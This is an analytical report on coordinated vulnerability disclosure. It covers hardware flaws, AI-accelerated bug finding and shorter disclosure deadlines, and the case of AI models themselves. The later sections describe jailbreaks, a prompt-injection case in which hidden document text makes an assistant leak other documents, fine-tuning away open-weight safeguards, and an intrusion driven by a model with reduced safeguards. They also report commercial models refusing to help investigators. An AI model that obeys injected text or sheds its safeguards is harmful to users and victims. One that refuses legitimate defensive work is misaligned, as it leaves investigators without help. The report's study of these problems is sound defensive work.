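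Large companies had updates ready or nearly ready, but many smaller cloud providers learned of the flaws from the news, as did CERT/CC. Its first notice recommended replacing the processor, but it soon recommended installing updates instead. The updates made the flaws harder to exploit, but they slowed computers somewhat and left the shortcut in place. Later that month, Intel told customers to stop installing one of them because it made some computers restart. Still, no large wave of attacks followed, so the seven months were probably worthwhile.

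On 27 September 2019 a researcher known as axi0mX published checkm8, a working exploit for the permanent start-up code in every iPhone from the 4S to the X, without first giving Apple time to respond. He said Apple had patched a related flaw in 2018, in code it could still change, and that many researchers must have seen the patch. Apple could have done little during an embargo, since the exploit didn't work on the new phones it had launched in September 2018. An attacker needed a cable and physical access to the phone, and the exploit did not reveal the owner's passcode. Within weeks other developers had built a tool that let owners install software Apple hadn't approved. Forensic companies soon used the exploit to extract data from seized phones.

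American freight trains carry a device on the last carriage that can apply the brakes when the locomotive sends a radio command. The command includes a checksum, which catches accidental errors but doesn't prove who sent it, so anyone with a suitable radio can forge the command. Neil Smith reported this in 2012 to the government body that became part of CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. According to SecurityWeek's *Train Brakes Can Be Hacked Over Radio*, Smith said the Association of American Railroads wanted the attack proven on real trains, which was too dangerous. He learned much later that somebody had reported the same weakness to the association in 2005.

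The flaw was public for most of that time. Boston Review published Smith's findings in 2016, and the association disputed them. Eric Reuter found the flaw independently and gave technical details at DEF CON in 2018. Smith resubmitted his report in 2024, and CISA's *End-of-Train and Head-of-Train Remote Linking Protocol (Update C)* (2025) dates the agency's first public advisory to 10 July 2025.

The railways will have to upgrade about 70,000 devices, starting in 2026. Smith says a radio costing under $500 could stop trains from a long way off. CISA, which knew of no attacks, says an attacker would need access to the tracks, deep knowledge of the protocol and special equipment. But in 2023 somebody stopped 20 trains in Poland by broadcasting an unencrypted radio command.

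### How much to publish, and when

The usual compromise is limited disclosure, which means publishing some details but keeping the method private. Users can then stop relying on the product, and unskilled attackers have nothing to copy. But the method does not stay secret for long once specialists take an interest. The Nijmegen group had the whole Mifare cipher about nine weeks after Nohl and Plötz withheld part of it, and Caudill and Wilson needed about seven weeks to reproduce BadUSB, though thieves might take longer than these researchers did.

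Publishing only partial detail also makes it easier for a manufacturer to deny the flaw, as the USB company did. Showing the attack to an independent expert helps, though few finders can get an intelligence service to come and look. And some flaws are like Larder's, where the description gives away the method. A radio engineer who reads that the train brakes don't check who sent a command would need little more to work out the attack.

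The argument for a long embargo is that hardware takes years to redesign. Project Zero has occasionally given hardware flaws more time and will continue to do so under its latest rules, according to Help Net Security's *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not*. But somebody else may find the flaw during an embargo long enough for users to replace their devices. At RAND's rediscovery rate of 5.7% a year, the chance of this over ten years is 44%, and at the 15% that Herr, Schneier and Morris estimated, it is 80%. Those rates come from software and may not apply to chips, but at least three people or groups seem to have found the train-brake flaw independently.

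A shorter embargo protects few people by itself. If cars last fifteen years and owners replace them at a steady rate, only 13% of the vulnerable cars would leave the road in two years, even if the carmaker stopped selling them on the first day. NXP's request for a two-year embargo would have been more persuasive with a schedule for replacing the cards. Without a schedule, customers keep buying a product that its maker knows is broken, and the embargo helps the maker sell it.

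Finders can also hold back the details until users have some protection. The Dutch government's tighter door checks and the Linux memory change are examples of such protection, and both depended on telling people other than the manufacturer. Each additional person told makes a leak more likely, and those left out, like the smaller cloud companies, start protecting their systems later. Some flaws have no useful mitigation. Siemens, which makes some of the train devices, said that it planned no software fix and could not offer countermeasures for its own products. CISA's advisory recommended firewalls and keeping control systems off the internet, which would not stop a forged radio signal. Waiting for a mitigation makes sense only when somebody has identified one and is working on it.

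Finally, a finder can publish to force replacement. Caudill and Wilson hoped for this, and the Dutch ticketing company did have to plan for a new card. But much of the pressure on the company came before the scientific paper appeared. Television news had shown a student walking through the Rotterdam metro gates with a device that imitated a disposable ticket, and the March announcement followed. Parliament and the minister could act on the broadcast and the announcement without knowing the cipher. The railways faced no comparable pressure in 2016 or 2018, and according to Smith neither the article nor the talk moved the association to act. Publicity seems to lead to replacement when somebody can order it and pay for it. Otherwise the decision is left to owners, and a person with a ten-year-old car is unlikely to buy another because of a conference paper.

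For most of these flaws, the best course is close to what the Nijmegen group did. It immediately told those who could protect the most dangerous sites, warned the public within days, and published its explanation of the flaw on a date the manufacturer had known for months. Publishing a working attack tool is harder to justify than it is for a patchable flaw, because it can't speed up a patch when none is possible. The exceptions are cases where the manufacturer denies the flaw after a private demonstration, and cases like checkm8, where the attack requires physical access to the device and owners benefit from the tool.

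## Has AI bug-finding made the 90-day deadline obsolete?

Vendors can patch most vulnerabilities, unlike those in a train brake or a car key, so the finder has to decide how long to give the vendor. Within four days in November 2026, Project Zero and Anthropic, the AI company that develops the Claude models, both announced that 90 days was too long. Their main argument was that large language models (LLMs), AI systems trained on vast amounts of text and code, find flaws so easily that a reported flaw is unlikely to stay secret for three months. The risk of waiting has probably grown, but it is much less clear that the people who receive the reports can work three times as fast.

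### The new schedules

*Policy and Disclosure* (Silvanovich, 2026) set out Project Zero's new rule on 13 November. Under the rule, called "Full X", the team publishes a flaw X days after reporting it, whether or not a patch exists. X is 90 for now, and will fall to 60 on 2 February 2027 and to 30 on 3 January 2028. The new rule drops the extra month for users under "90+30" and the 14-day grace period. Google's seven-day policy still covers flaws that attackers are already exploiting. The team may publish early if someone else has already done so or if the vendor asks, and it may still allow more time for hardware.

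Silvanovich gave three reasons. First, LLMs help attackers find and exploit flaws sooner, and make it more likely that several people will find the same one. Second, they help attackers work out a flaw from its patch, so quickly that she called a delay of zero "a reasonable, though imperfect, model". On that assumption, withholding details for a month after the patch would protect nobody, and might make users think they had time to install it. Third, Project Zero now finds several flaws a week in products where it used to find a few a year. It can't keep negotiating with vendors over whether each one counts as fixed, but it can have a program apply a fixed date.

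Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) followed on 16 November. For flaws that Anthropic reports from 1 January 2027, the deadline will be 30 days if the severity is high or critical and 45 days otherwise. Once a patch is out, Anthropic will withhold the full technical details for 30 days, down from 45. If a maintainer doesn't answer, Anthropic will aim to call in a coordinator after 15 days instead of 30. It will negotiate longer periods for software that is hard to update, such as critical infrastructure, and for flaws in technical standards. Its earlier policy, *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* (2026), let a vendor close to a fix ask for 14 more days. Anthropic says the rest of that policy still applies, so a serious flaw could presumably stay private for 44 days without a patch.

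The table shows when the full details become public if nobody gets an extension or an exception.

| Vendor releases the patch on | Project Zero, 2021 to November 2026 | Project Zero, now | Project Zero, from February 2027 | Project Zero, from January 2028 | Anthropic, serious flaws, from January 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 20 | Day 50 | Day 90 | Day 60 | Day 30 | Day 50 |
| Day 47 | Day 77 | Day 90 | Day 60 | Day 30 | Day 30 |
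| Day 83 | Day 113 | Day 90 | Day 60 | Day 30 | Day 30 |
| Never | Day 90 | Day 90 | Day 60 | Day 30 | Day 30 |

Project Zero's first step gives some vendors more secrecy than before. If a vendor patches on day 20, the details now stay private for another 70 days, up from 30, even though Silvanovich thinks secrecy after a patch is worth almost nothing. The new rule, "Full 90", is the one the team tried in 2020 minus the grace period, and that trial did not noticeably speed up patches. Any pressure on vendors will have to come from deadlines shorter than 90 days.

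The two organisations disagree mainly about how long users should have to install a patch. From 2028, a vendor that patches a Project Zero flaw on day 29 leaves its customers one day to install the patch before the details are published. Under Anthropic's policy, those customers would have until day 59. But if the patch slips to day 31, Anthropic will already have published the details, so vendors have a strong incentive to meet the deadline.

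For Larder, a report on 2 March with a 30-day deadline would mean publication on 1 April. If the vendor hurried, it would have the patch on 22 March, and practically all customers would have installed it by 21 April. With the 90-day deadline, they were not safe until 19 June. The shorter deadline would therefore protect them about two months sooner, if the vendor can work that fast. Both cases get nine on the six-event score because the events happen in the same order.

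### Severity, and a policy without dates

Project Zero ignores severity when it sets a disclosure deadline. Silvanovich argues that severity affects how much harm attackers can do with a flaw, but not how likely they are to find it. This is true, but a finder choosing a deadline should also consider harm. A better argument is that severity increases the harm from disclosing either too late or too early. If a flaw is ten times as damaging, both secret attacks during a long embargo and open attacks after publication without a patch do ten times the harm, so the best deadline hardly changes.

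Severity matters more to a volunteer with fifty reports and one free evening, because she has to decide which to fix first. Anthropic's two deadlines, which depend on severity, help her decide. Project Zero needs them less because it reports only flaws of substantial severity, while many of the flaws Anthropic has published are rated low or medium. But Anthropic generally accepts the maintainer's rating when they disagree, so a maintainer could gain 15 days by rating a serious flaw as medium.

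OpenAI does not commit to a disclosure timeline. Under its *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (September 2025), it normally publishes a flaw in someone else's software only with the vendor's consent. It may publish without consent if attacks are under way, if the vendor can't be reached or hasn't acted diligently, or if the public interest requires it. Those exceptions would cover almost any publication OpenAI wanted to make, but a vendor can't tell in advance when OpenAI will use them, so it has little reason to hurry. Project Zero's fixed deadlines were meant to solve this problem. OpenAI expected the policy to change substantially as AI automated more security work.

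### How often does someone else find the same flaw?

The best-known argument against the 90-day deadline comes from Himanshu Anand, a security analyst at Cloudflare. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* reports that in April 2026 he told an online store about a flaw that let anyone complete a purchase without paying. The store replied that he was the eleventh person to report it in six weeks, and Anand asked how many others had found it without reporting it.

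Ten other finders in 42 days is an extreme rate, about 0.24 a day. At that rate, the rediscovery formula, 1 − e^(−λT), gives an 81% chance that someone else finds the flaw within a week and a chance of over 99.9% within 30 days. A 30-day embargo would be as useless as a 90-day one, and the store would have had to fix the flaw within a day or two.

But we can't infer from one anecdote how often flaws in general have many finders. Suppose that 99 flaws have one finder each and a hundredth flaw has eleven. Only 1% of the flaws have more than one finder, yet 11 of the 110 finders, or 10%, reported that flaw. So even if such flaws are rare, many finders will have a story like this, and the most striking stories get retold. The flaw Anand reported was also in a store's payment process, where many people look because a mistake is worth money. And the first report was about six weeks old when Anand's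 arrived, so the case also reflects a slow vendor.

Google's *Expanding Transparency* says its bug-bounty programme now receives 15 times as many duplicate reports as in 2023. The chance that a given flaw has a second finder has probably risen by less than that, because total reports must also have grown a lot, though Google doesn't say by how much. Anthropic says it is seeing more rediscovery as models improve, but gives no rate. Its *About this dashboard* (2026) says the company lowered three of its totals in November because many of the flaws it had reported were duplicates of its own other findings. This suggests that its models keep finding the same flaws, but it doesn't measure what other people find with other models.

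Lbath and colleagues note that three parties reported the same PHP flaw within six weeks in autumn 2026. They also report that Linux maintainers now ask people to treat any bug they find with an LLM as already public.

Since nobody has published a current rate, the table starts from RAND's older estimate and multiplies it.

| Assumed rate of rediscovery | Within 30 days | Within 60 days | Within 90 days |
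|---|---|---|---|
| RAND's estimate (5.7% a year) | 0.5% | 1.0% | 1.4% |
| Three times RAND's rate | 1.4% | 2.9% | 4.2% |
| Fifteen times RAND's rate | 7.0% | 13.5% | 19.5% |
| The rate in Anand's case | Over 99.9% | Almost certain | Almost certain |

If others now independently find the same bug at three times the old rate, a 30-day embargo carries roughly the same risk as a 90-day embargo did before. If the rate has risen fifteenfold, a 30-day embargo is riskier than a 90-day embargo used to be, but much safer than a 90-day embargo is now.

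Even if rediscovery were fifteen times as common as RAND estimated, it would not be enough to justify a strict deadline. At RAND's rate, an extra month after day 90 was worth granting if it had a one-in-sixty chance of producing a patch. At fifteen times that rate, the chance would have to be a little over one in five. A vendor with a patch in testing could easily meet that threshold, but one that is merely asking for time might not.

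### Copy Fail and Dirty Frag

Anand also cited two flaws in the Linux kernel. According to The Decoder, a team called Xint Code published the first, Copy Fail, in late April 2026 after finding it with an hour-long AI scan. A 732-byte script gave an attacker full control of nearly any Linux system released since 2017. Within days, Iranian attackers were exploiting the flaw to take over servers.

About a week later, the researcher Hyunwoo Kim disclosed Dirty Frag, which also gives an attacker full control by corrupting the kernel's cached copies of files. He had agreed on a five-day embargo with the distributors that package Linux for users. The embargo broke within hours because others had independently found and published the same class of flaw. No distributor had a patch ready, and Microsoft confirmed attacks within 24 hours.

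The attacks that The Decoder describes for Copy Fail came after the team had published, so they show how quickly attackers use a working script, not that anyone had secretly rediscovered the flaw. Break-ins followed scripts in the 1990s too, although they took weeks or months. The AI reduced the effort needed to find the flaw, which people had missed for nine years.

Dirty Frag is better evidence of rediscovery. But its embargo lasted only five days, and a 30-day deadline would have failed just as a 90-day one would. The rediscovery may also have happened when it did because Copy Fail had just shown people where to look. Ozment noticed a similar run of image-handling flaws in 2004. An embargo is probably weakest just after someone publishes a similar flaw, and a deadline set months earlier can't allow for that.

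### From a patch to an exploit

Anand's remaining example is about how quickly a bug can be exploited after a patch is released. When the developers of React, a widely used tool for building websites, released several security fixes, he compared the old code with the new and had a working exploit in 30 minutes with an LLM's help. He says skilled people used to need days. His exploit could only make a test application stop working, and React's source code is public, so this was easier than taking over a phone. In 2003 attackers needed about two weeks to turn Microsoft's patch into the exploits behind Blaster.

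AI models have also written exploits for harder targets. Lbath and colleagues cite a report by Anthropic that its Claude Mythos Preview model wrote exploits for browser engines within hours, starting from public patches. They also cite a demonstration in which GLM 5.3, a model that anyone can download, developed attacks against six Firefox releases using only information that was public when each release came out.

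If attackers can do this routinely, Project Zero is right that a month of silence after a patch keeps the details only from defenders, who could use them to write detection rules. But patches reach users slowly. In one study that Lbath and colleagues cite, half of the vulnerable machines were patched within 27 days through silent automatic updates, and within 41 days through manual ones. In companies, a patch for software on employees' computers can take more than six months to reach 90% of them. So about half the users may still be exposed when Anthropic's month ends, and nearly all may be when Project Zero publishes a day or two after a late patch.

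Withholding a vulnerability's details still stops attackers who can run an exploit script but can't write one, even with an LLM. Nobody has measured how many such attackers remain. Until someone does, Anthropic's policy of withholding the details for a month seems the more cautious choice. Administrators lose some useful information, but they can install the patch without it.

### What public records show so far

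If LLMs had already transformed the race between attackers and defenders, records of real flaws should show it. Lbath and colleagues examined a decade of those records in a preprint that has not been peer reviewed. The main public catalogue, CVE, gained 89,749 records between January and October 2026, up from 39,638 in the same months of 2025. More of them are severe, and people are reporting many more severe bugs that are at least ten years old.

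The time from report to fix has hardly changed. Lbath and colleagues analyzed 1,417 advisories from the Zero Day Initiative (ZDI), which gives vendors 120 days. In every year from 2016 to 2026, the median time to a fix was between 96 and 119 days. The latest quarter's median was 148 days, the highest in the series, but that quarter's data cover only six weeks and 28 cases. Google Chrome's median for outside reports did fall, from 50 days in 2020–2023 to 36–45 days in 2026, and to 16–26 days for reports that credited an AI system.

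The ZDI medians count only flaws that vendors fixed. Suppose vendors receive ten reports a year. In the first year they fix all ten in 100 days, and in the second they fix five in 100 days and never fix the rest. The median is 100 days in both years, although users are much worse off in the second. A median of fixed cases therefore cannot show that vendors "kept meeting the deadline", as Lbath and colleagues conclude. The medians do sit just under ZDI's 120-day limit, which fits the idea that vendors take whatever time they have. That would favour a shorter deadline, though ZDI's flaws and vendors differ from Project Zero's.

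The time from disclosure to attack hasn't shortened noticeably either. Among flaws that CISA added to its catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities within 90 days of their CVE record, the median delay was two to five days in every year from 2022 to 2026. Between 24% and 30% were listed by the day of the record, with no trend. The median time from the record to exploit code for new flaws was five days in 2026, up from one or two days from 2020 to 2025.

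Mandiant, Google's incident-response company, reports that the average time from a patch to the first observed attack fell from 63 days in 2018–2019 to five in 2023. It estimates that in 2025 attacks began an average of seven days before the patch. This gives vendors a reason to release patches faster, but it is weak evidence that AI is responsible, because most of the fall came before LLMs could find flaws in real software.

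Lbath and colleagues offer two explanations for the lack of change. Defenders may have handled more flaws at the same speed, or attackers may not yet use LLMs widely or in ways that the catalogues record. Their attack data cover only flaws published by mid-July 2026, about three months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so attackers may not have caught up yet. Some appear to be trying. Infosecurity Magazine reported in November that Google's threat analysts had found an exposed server with an attacker's tool for researching flaws and turning them into weapons.

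Project Zero's schedule allows for some of this uncertainty, because its 30-day limit doesn't start until 2028. Anthropic's starts in weeks.

### Five thousand reports and 629 patches

A deadline is based on the assumption that somebody has time to fix the flaw. Anthropic (2026) publishes a dashboard of the flaws its models have found in open-source software. By 2 November, the company had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 projects. Maintainers had acknowledged 3,635 of them, and Anthropic knew of patches for 629, about one in eight of those reported.

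Maintainers haven't necessarily missed the deadline on the other seven-eighths. Anthropic sent some reports only days before the count, and it calls the number of patches a lagging indicator because patches take a long time to write. Some projects may have fixed a flaw without Anthropic noticing. Anthropic also sent most reports without an independent check, sometimes because the maintainer asked for raw findings, so some are false alarms.

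Still, some serious flaws have passed the old deadline. Anthropic is giving the maintainers 30 more days before it publishes them, and hasn't said how many such flaws there are. Zorz (2026), in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*, points out that these flaws have already passed a deadline three times as long as the new one. He adds that the new policy excludes flaws that no human has reviewed, such as those from Anthropic's free scanning service, and that the company did not say what deadline applies to them.

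How the reports arrive seems to matter a great deal. Lbath and colleagues compared the share that led to a fix:

| Who reported | Reports | Share fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Project Zero, 2019–2021 | 376 | 93% |
| Big Sleep, Google's AI bug-finder | 87 | 94% |
| syzbot, an automated tester older than LLMs, within 90 days | 8,387 | 26% |
| XBOW, an AI system, through HackerOne | 1,060 | 12% |
| Anthropic, after review by an outside firm | 1,871 | 25% |
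| Anthropic, sent directly | 3,216 | 5% |

The first two programmes sent a few carefully checked reports, while the rest sent reports in bulk. The programmes also differ in the age, severity and accuracy of their reports, so volume doesn't explain the whole gap. But maintainers were leaving most syzbot reports unfixed after 90 days well before LLMs arrived, which suggests the limit is how much work people can take on.

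Anthropic tries to agree on a pace with each project before it sends a large batch, and includes a proposed patch where it can. Pacing helps maintainers, but it is hard to reconcile with the argument for shorter deadlines, because the clock starts only when Anthropic sends the report. Its outside firms had confirmed 6,009 flaws by November, and 1,862 had gone to maintainers by that route. Some of the rest are duplicates, but Anthropic says many confirmed flaws are waiting because it lacks the capacity to report them. If other people's models are likely to find the same flaws, users are exposed during that wait too, and no deadline limits it.

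### Critics and defenders of 30 days

The vendors that Project Zero consulted raised three objections. Publishing sooner would give attackers unfixed flaws while vendors were still speeding up their processes. Vendors might fix flaws reported by Project Zero ahead of more dangerous ones without a deadline. And a vendor that knew it couldn't meet the date might stop trying. Project Zero phased in its rule largely because of these objections, but the second applies just as much in 2028. That problem will get worse if several organisations send reports with 30-day deadlines, because each will want the flaws it reported fixed first.

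ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines* quotes the researcher Marcus Hutchins, who fears that maintainers are "just going to burn out and give up". Josh Bressers of VulnCheck, a company that tracks exploited flaws, thinks security teams are "well past the point" where patching faster would help. Silvanovich answered that volunteer projects had taken under 30 days to fix every flaw Project Zero reported to them in 2026, except one that took 31.

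Her figure is strong evidence that volunteers can fix a well-reported bug quickly. It doesn't answer Hutchins, because Project Zero sends few reports and checks each one, while other projects face hundreds of reports from several sources. Her team's tables also show that large companies, including Google, are often slower. A 30-day limit would put the most pressure on these companies, which have paid staff.

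Ivan Milenkovic of the security company Qualys told Infosecurity Magazine that the vendors' objection was fair, "but the alternative was letting attackers set the deadline". That is true of a flaw that attackers have already found, but if they haven't found it, they learn of it from Project Zero's publication.

### When vendors have the tools themselves

Deadlines exist because the finder of a flaw can't fix it. AI has also made it easier for vendors to find flaws in their own software. In April 2026 Anthropic began Project Glasswing, which gave a small group of large American firms early access to Mythos Preview, a model that can find flaws and write exploits with little human help. To study the effect, Mosk compared 13 of these firms, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic, with Chinese technology firms that Anthropic's terms excluded.

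The firms with access more than doubled their disclosures, by about 36 flaws per firm each month, and fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. The share of their flaws that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure fell by 0.9 percentage points from 1.4%, or by about two-thirds. Most of that drop was in zero-days.

The share of published flaws that attackers exploited fell only because firms published more flaws, while the number exploited did not change. Suppose a firm publishes 1,000 flaws and attackers exploit 14 of them, or 1.4%. If it later publishes 2,500 and attackers still exploit 14, the share drops below 0.6%, but users suffer as many attacks as before. Mosk thinks the firms were finding flaws that attackers had not reached yet. If so, their work will prevent later attacks, but the study's period was too short to show this. The study does show that publishing many more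 flaws did not bring more attacks on them.

Mosk acknowledges other limits. Anthropic chose the firms, the Chinese firms work under different disclosure rules, and he could see when vendors released fixes but not when users installed them. He also found that outside researchers who had worked only on the Glasswing firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws there and about two and a half times as many in other vendors' products. Some of those vendors will have fewer staff and weaker tools, and they will receive the extra reports just as the deadlines shorten.

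A deadline works by putting pressure on a vendor that could fix a flaw but would rather do something else. For a large company that can scan its own code and write patches with the same models as its attackers, 30 days looks reasonable, and Google's late Android fixes suggest that some companies still need the pressure. A volunteer maintainer who can't keep up can't respond by working faster, so a shorter deadline mostly means that attackers read about the flaw sooner. She needs fewer reports at a time, each with a tested patch. Anthropic probably helps her users more by agreeing on a pace for reports than by cutting 60 days from the deadline.

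## Which assumptions of disclosure fail for released AI models?

Companies that build AI models also receive reports of flaws in them. Some are ordinary bugs in the surrounding software, such as a server that shows one customer another's conversations, and coordinated disclosure handles these the same way it would handle Larder's missing login check. Flaws in the model itself are harder to handle because its behaviour depends on its weights, billions of numbers set during training, and no programmer can point to a faulty line of code. A jailbreak, for example, is an input that gets a model to answer a request its developer trained it to refuse.

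Coordinated disclosure takes five things for granted:

- one party can fix the flaw;
- a complete fix is possible;
- the fix reaches the people in danger;
- it leaves the rest of the product working;
- once the fix is out, the published details help defenders more than attackers.

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* raised doubts about these assumptions in 2018, asking what "patching" would mean for an AI system. It also asked whether people should presume such systems vulnerable until proven secure, in which case telling developers privately would have little point. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (2023) reports on a workshop where the "unpatchability" of AI flaws was a major topic.

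How badly the assumptions fail depends mostly on who runs the model. A hosted model runs on its developer's servers, and users send it requests over the internet. An open-weight model has weights that anyone can download, copy and run.

| What disclosure assumes | Hosted model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| One party can fix the flaw | Yes, in its own model, but other companies' models may share the flaw | The developer controls only the next version |
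| A complete fix is possible | Often only a partial one | Often only a partial one, and users can remove it |
| The fix reaches the people in danger | At once | Only if whoever holds each copy chooses to update |
| The rest keeps working | The fix may block legitimate requests | The same, and users who adapted the old version must start again |
| Details then help defenders more | Perhaps, if other developers have fixed the flaw too | Doubtful, because attackers can keep the old version |

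### A model on its developer's servers

When someone reports a jailbreak in a hosted model, the developer can filter requests and answers or train the model further. As with other hosted services, "fix ready" (F) and "fix deployed" (D) happen at almost the same time, so the full twelve points are possible in principle.

It is hard to know whether F has happened. Larder's export page either checks for a login or doesn't. But Longpre and colleagues, who designed the FLARE-AI reporting system, point out that a model has no clear line between being exploitable and not, because its answers vary by chance. Suppose a jailbreak works in 2% of attempts before the developer's fix and 0.1% after it. Someone who tries 100 times has an 87% chance of at least one success before the fix (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰) and a 10% chance after it. With 1,000 tries, the chance after the fix is 63%. The developer and the finder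 could fairly disagree about whether this twentyfold drop in the success rate counts as a fix.

A filter that blocks one wording may miss another that has the same effect, so the same flaw can be reported again as if it were new. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), which examines safeguards for open-weight models, notes that even heavily protected closed models remain vulnerable to jailbreaks. The developer also controls the evidence, because users often can't see which version of a service they are using, and the person who reported a flaw may be unable to reproduce it after the developer changes the service.

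Some jailbreaks work on several companies' models, but the developer of a hosted model can fix only its own. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* asks finders to send a separate report to each company affected. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors. If the finder tells only one company and publishes once that company has a fix, the others learn of the jailbreak from the publication, much as small cloud providers learned of Spectre from the news.

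One product can have two vendors. Suppose Larder's maker uses another company's model to add an assistant that answers questions about a firm's documents. A researcher finds that text hidden in one document can make the assistant reveal other documents. This is a prompt injection, in which a model treats text from an untrusted source as instructions. Larder's maker can limit which documents the assistant may open but can't retrain the model, and the model's developer may not know how Larder uses it. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, recommend that makers of such products either pass reports on to the model's developer or tell finders whose model they use.

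In an extreme case, a vulnerability has no specific vendor. *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (2021) cites a CERT/CC vulnerability note about classifiers, programs that sort inputs into categories. According to the note's title, an attacker can cause arbitrary errors in any classifier trained by gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting weights in small steps. A list of affected vendors would include nearly everyone who uses machine learning.

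Fixes can also hinder defenders. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) describes the aftermath of an intrusion into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. An AI model that OpenAI was running with reduced safeguards drove the intrusion. Hugging Face said that commercial models refused to analyse the attackers' material, so its staff used GLM 5.2, an open-weight model that they could run themselves. Software patches sometimes break things by accident, but a stricter safeguard will usually refuse some legitimate requests, because an investigator and an attacker may ask about the same code.

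### A model that anyone can download

Once a developer has released a model's weights, it has no control over the copies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that the host of a closed model can roll out a fix to everyone, whereas an open-weight developer can't guarantee that users will adopt an update. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), by the AI-safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, makes the same point about release. A company can decide later to release a closed model's weights, but it can't undo the release. Z.AI makes the GLM models and gains from openness, so it had no obvious reason to exaggerate the problem.

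How much this matters depends on whom the flaw endangers. If it endangers the people who run the model, as with Larder's assistant, they want the fix. Disclosure then works much as it does for other open-source software, with a patch gap and some users who never update. Firms that have fine-tuned the model (trained it further on their own data) must repeat this on the new version. Tse and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on harmless data weakened a model's safeguards, so a firm could undo part of the fix without knowing it.

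If the flaw instead lets the person running the model harm somebody else, the attacker is the one who would have to install the patch, and he wants to keep the flaw. Larder's customers, by contrast, could install a patch without the thieves being able to stop them.

An attacker who has a model's weights may not need a jailbreak, since he can retrain his copy to remove its safeguards and then pass it on to people who couldn't have done this themselves. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites analyses that found many open-weight models that people had fine-tuned to perform harmful tasks or to remove safeguards. It calls the techniques for preventing this "immature".

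Two things limit the danger, and both would be called mitigations in software security. Sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face can remove a model, which the 2026 safety report describes as a significant barrier to casual misuse, though this doesn't affect copies that people already have. Tse and colleagues add that the largest models take a lot of computing power and expertise to run and modify, so the risk of their misuse comes mostly from well-resourced groups.

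*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) objects that restricting open weights addresses the wrong problem, because researchers have also removed safeguards from a hosted model by using the fine-tuning service its developer sold. This is a good reason not to treat hosted models as safe. But a host can inspect the training data that customers send, close an account or withdraw the service, and the developer of an open-weight model has none of these remedies.

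### A deadline with nobody to press

For flaws that let people misuse an open-weight model, the fix is never deployed (D), because attackers would have to update their own copies. If the developer's next version counts as the fix, the best possible order is V, F, P, X, A, which scores nine of the twelve points when D is treated as last. If a fix has to work on copies that people have already downloaded, it is never ready (F) either, and the best score is six, the same as for unpatchable chips and travel cards. The cards eventually wear out, but a downloaded file can last as long as somebody keeps it.

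The score of nine is too generous because the scoring leaves out time. Larder also got nine, with a 90-day deadline, but nearly all its customers were safe by 19 June, while the old copies of the model remain dangerous.

A disclosure deadline is meant to get vulnerable software fixed, but it can't do this for copies of an open-weight model that are already in circulation. Whatever the developer does in the 90 days after receiving a report, those copies will remain just as vulnerable. The finder can still press the developer to improve the next version or warn users, but it would be unreasonable to blame the developer for not fixing the old copies by the deadline.

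### What publication can still do

*NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* (2025) notes that published flaws normally come with advice on how to fix them or limit the damage. For an open-weight model, the only advice available may be on how to limit the damage, but some people can use it.

Disclosure most immediately benefits those who have built products on the model, because they inherit its flaws. Tse and colleagues warn that if many products use the same few models, one flaw can cause failures in all of them. A firm that learns of the flaw can add its own filter, reduce what the model is allowed to do, or switch to another model. To do so, it needs to know which versions have the flaw and what could go wrong, but usually not the exact input that triggers it. In this respect, a model flaw can be easier to announce safely than Larder's flaw, whose description revealed the method.

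Publication also helps developers with the next release. The finder can send the full method privately to the model's own developer, but advocates of publishing it argue that other developers need it too. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) argues that publishing a flaw, with some insight into its cause, pushes the original designers to fix it and teaches later ones what to avoid. A finder can't easily identify everyone who might train a model next year, so a paper may reach people whom private reports would miss. But anyone who kept a copy of the old model can read the paper too, even if the finder waits for the next version before publishing. It seems better to publish the cause and the evidence, and to share working examples only with developers who can show that they need them.

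Finally, regulators can use reports that no vendor can act on. They can't recall the model, but they can ask what its developer tested before release or set stricter requirements for the next one. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists tools for tracing harmful models in circulation back to their origin as a research priority, which suggests that regulators may struggle to tell whose model was involved in an incident. A regulator can receive the details in confidence, but a public account lets other researchers check the claim and lets people outside those private discussions ask why a regulator did nothing.

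### How developers receive reports

Piao and colleagues collected the disclosure policies of 264 companies that build AI products, covering changes up to August 2025. They found that 36% had no channel for reporting a flaw, and that only 48 companies (18%) mentioned flaws specific to AI. Those 48 treated different problems very differently:

| Problem reported | Times in scope | Times out of scope |
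|---|---|---|
| Access to data without permission | 9 | 0 |
| Extraction of the model (stealing it through its answers) | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination (false statements presented as fact) | 1 | 6 |

The numbers are small, but the pattern is clear. Companies nearly always want reports of flaws that expose customers' data or the company's own property. They are much less likely to accept reports of harmful model output, even though discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of the public incidents that Piao and colleagues linked to these companies. The database behind that figure relies on news reports, which tend to miss little-publicized technical break-ins.

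The companies' reasons for excluding jailbreaks from bug bounties resemble the failed assumptions. OpenAI said that such problems "cannot be fixed directly". Google said that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and that preventing all of them might be infeasible. Meta cited results that nobody could consistently reproduce. Google's point about the session is true of the service's security, but a jailbreak may harm someone who has never used the service. Excluding jailbreaks from a bug bounty is reasonable if a company would otherwise have to pay for an endless supply of them. Having no other place to report them would be much harder to defend, and companies such as Google and OpenAI do have separate channels.

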